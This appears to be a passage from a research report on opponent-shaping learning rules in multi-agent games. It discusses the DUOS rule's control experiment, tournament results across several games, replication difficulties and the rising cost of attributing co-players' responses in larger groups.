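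Researchers could easily fill the other places in a group game with random fixed players, and the method doesn't require access to any player's parameters. It would be much harder for an agent to identify those players. In a group of four, it would have to infer up to 51 probabilities to know its three co-players' memory-one strategies, compared with five for a single co-player. An extortioner also couldn't punish one co-player without hurting the others. Nobody has tested whether mutual extortion among three agents would lead to cooperation.

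### A discovered rule in a tournament

The best-controlled evidence of shaping in the four studies comes from DUOS, the update rule that Lee and colleagues found by trial and error. In their prisoner's dilemma, DUOS played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner, and both updated their policies after each match. Both started by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

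The researchers then repeated the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have depended on how DUOS changed its own behaviour during the matches. Souly and colleagues' group experiments had no such control.

DUOS treated copies of itself differently: they cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and 99.8% of the final rounds. Copies from different training runs cooperated about as often, so cooperation didn't require identical training histories. It did, however, follow training that credited both copies with the average of their payoffs.

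In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS had the highest average score although it scored less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. It did worse against other shapers in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each driver scores 3 if both swerve, but DUOS scored 0.07 a round against SHAPER, and SHAPER scored 0.27, because neither would swerve. In the Coin Game, training produced something close to an ordinary learning rule, and DUOS came third of five.

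Lee and colleagues also tried to enter Advantage Alignment and LOQA but couldn't reliably reproduce the published results of either method. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, and LOQA succeeded in one of six. They had to rebuild Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment because its code had not been released, so their version may be at fault. Still, the successful experiments with language models, Commons Harvest and InvestESG all come from overlapping teams, so independent replication is important for the evidence on larger groups.

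DUOS needs only its own match record and payoffs, and its training against exploiters could also be used in groups. In matching pennies, this training reduced an exploiter's potential gain from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. But DUOS estimates how its co-player behaves after each possible outcome of the previous round. A 20-round match can cover all four outcomes of a two-player game but is too short to cover all 32 outcomes of a five-player game.

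### When several co-players change at once

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's payoff can change because others have updated their policies, even if its own policy and the game stay the same. A shaper with only one co-player knows whose policy has changed, but in a group it faces an attribution problem. If co-player B starts to cooperate more, B may be responding to the shaper or to co-player C, who may in turn have been responding to the shaper.

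A similar problem occurs in teams that share a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of three drones that jointly improve a communications service, making it unclear which of them deserves the credit. *COSAC* (2026) studies teams whose members act in sequence, so updating one member's policy also changes how later members behave. With one existing method, errors in the estimated value of each member's actions grew along the sequence. A shaper needs this kind of estimate to learn which of its own actions worked.

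A simple example shows how much harder attribution becomes. Suppose each co-player's probability of cooperating is 25% plus half the share of its own co-players who cooperated in the previous round. The shaper chooses its moves at random and compares what happens after it cooperates with what happens after it defects. The table, calculated for this report, shows roughly how many rounds the shaper needs before the expected difference is twice the standard error.

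| Players | Effect of the shaper's cooperation on one co-player's probability of cooperating | Rounds needed to detect one co-player's response | Rounds needed to detect all co-players' combined response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percentage points | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 250 | 70 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1,300 | 170 |

A match of 20 rounds, the length used for both DUOS and the gemma models, is long enough with two players but too short even with three. The co-players' combined response is easier to detect than any individual's, so a shaper can learn that it influences the group well before it learns whom it influences. This may be enough in a public goods game, where only the number of contributors matters, but not for a shaper that wants to reward one promising co-player or find out who keeps free-riding.

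The example also assumes that the co-players' rules stay fixed while the shaper measures them. If the co-players updated their rules every 20 rounds, each would do so about a dozen times during the 250 rounds the shaper needs in a group of five. To measure its effect on their learning, the shaper would have to compare entire series of matches. SHAPER can do this in training because its variants all face copies of the same learners, but an agent deployed among real co-players can't restart them.

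Attribution is easier for experimenters because they can restart a group of learners. They could let the group learn alongside a shaper, then restart it with the shaper using its final policy throughout, as in the DUOS control. To test whether the shaper influences C through B's learning, they could repeat both runs with B's policy frozen. If C still became more cooperative with the changing shaper than with the fixed one, that effect must not have required B to learn.
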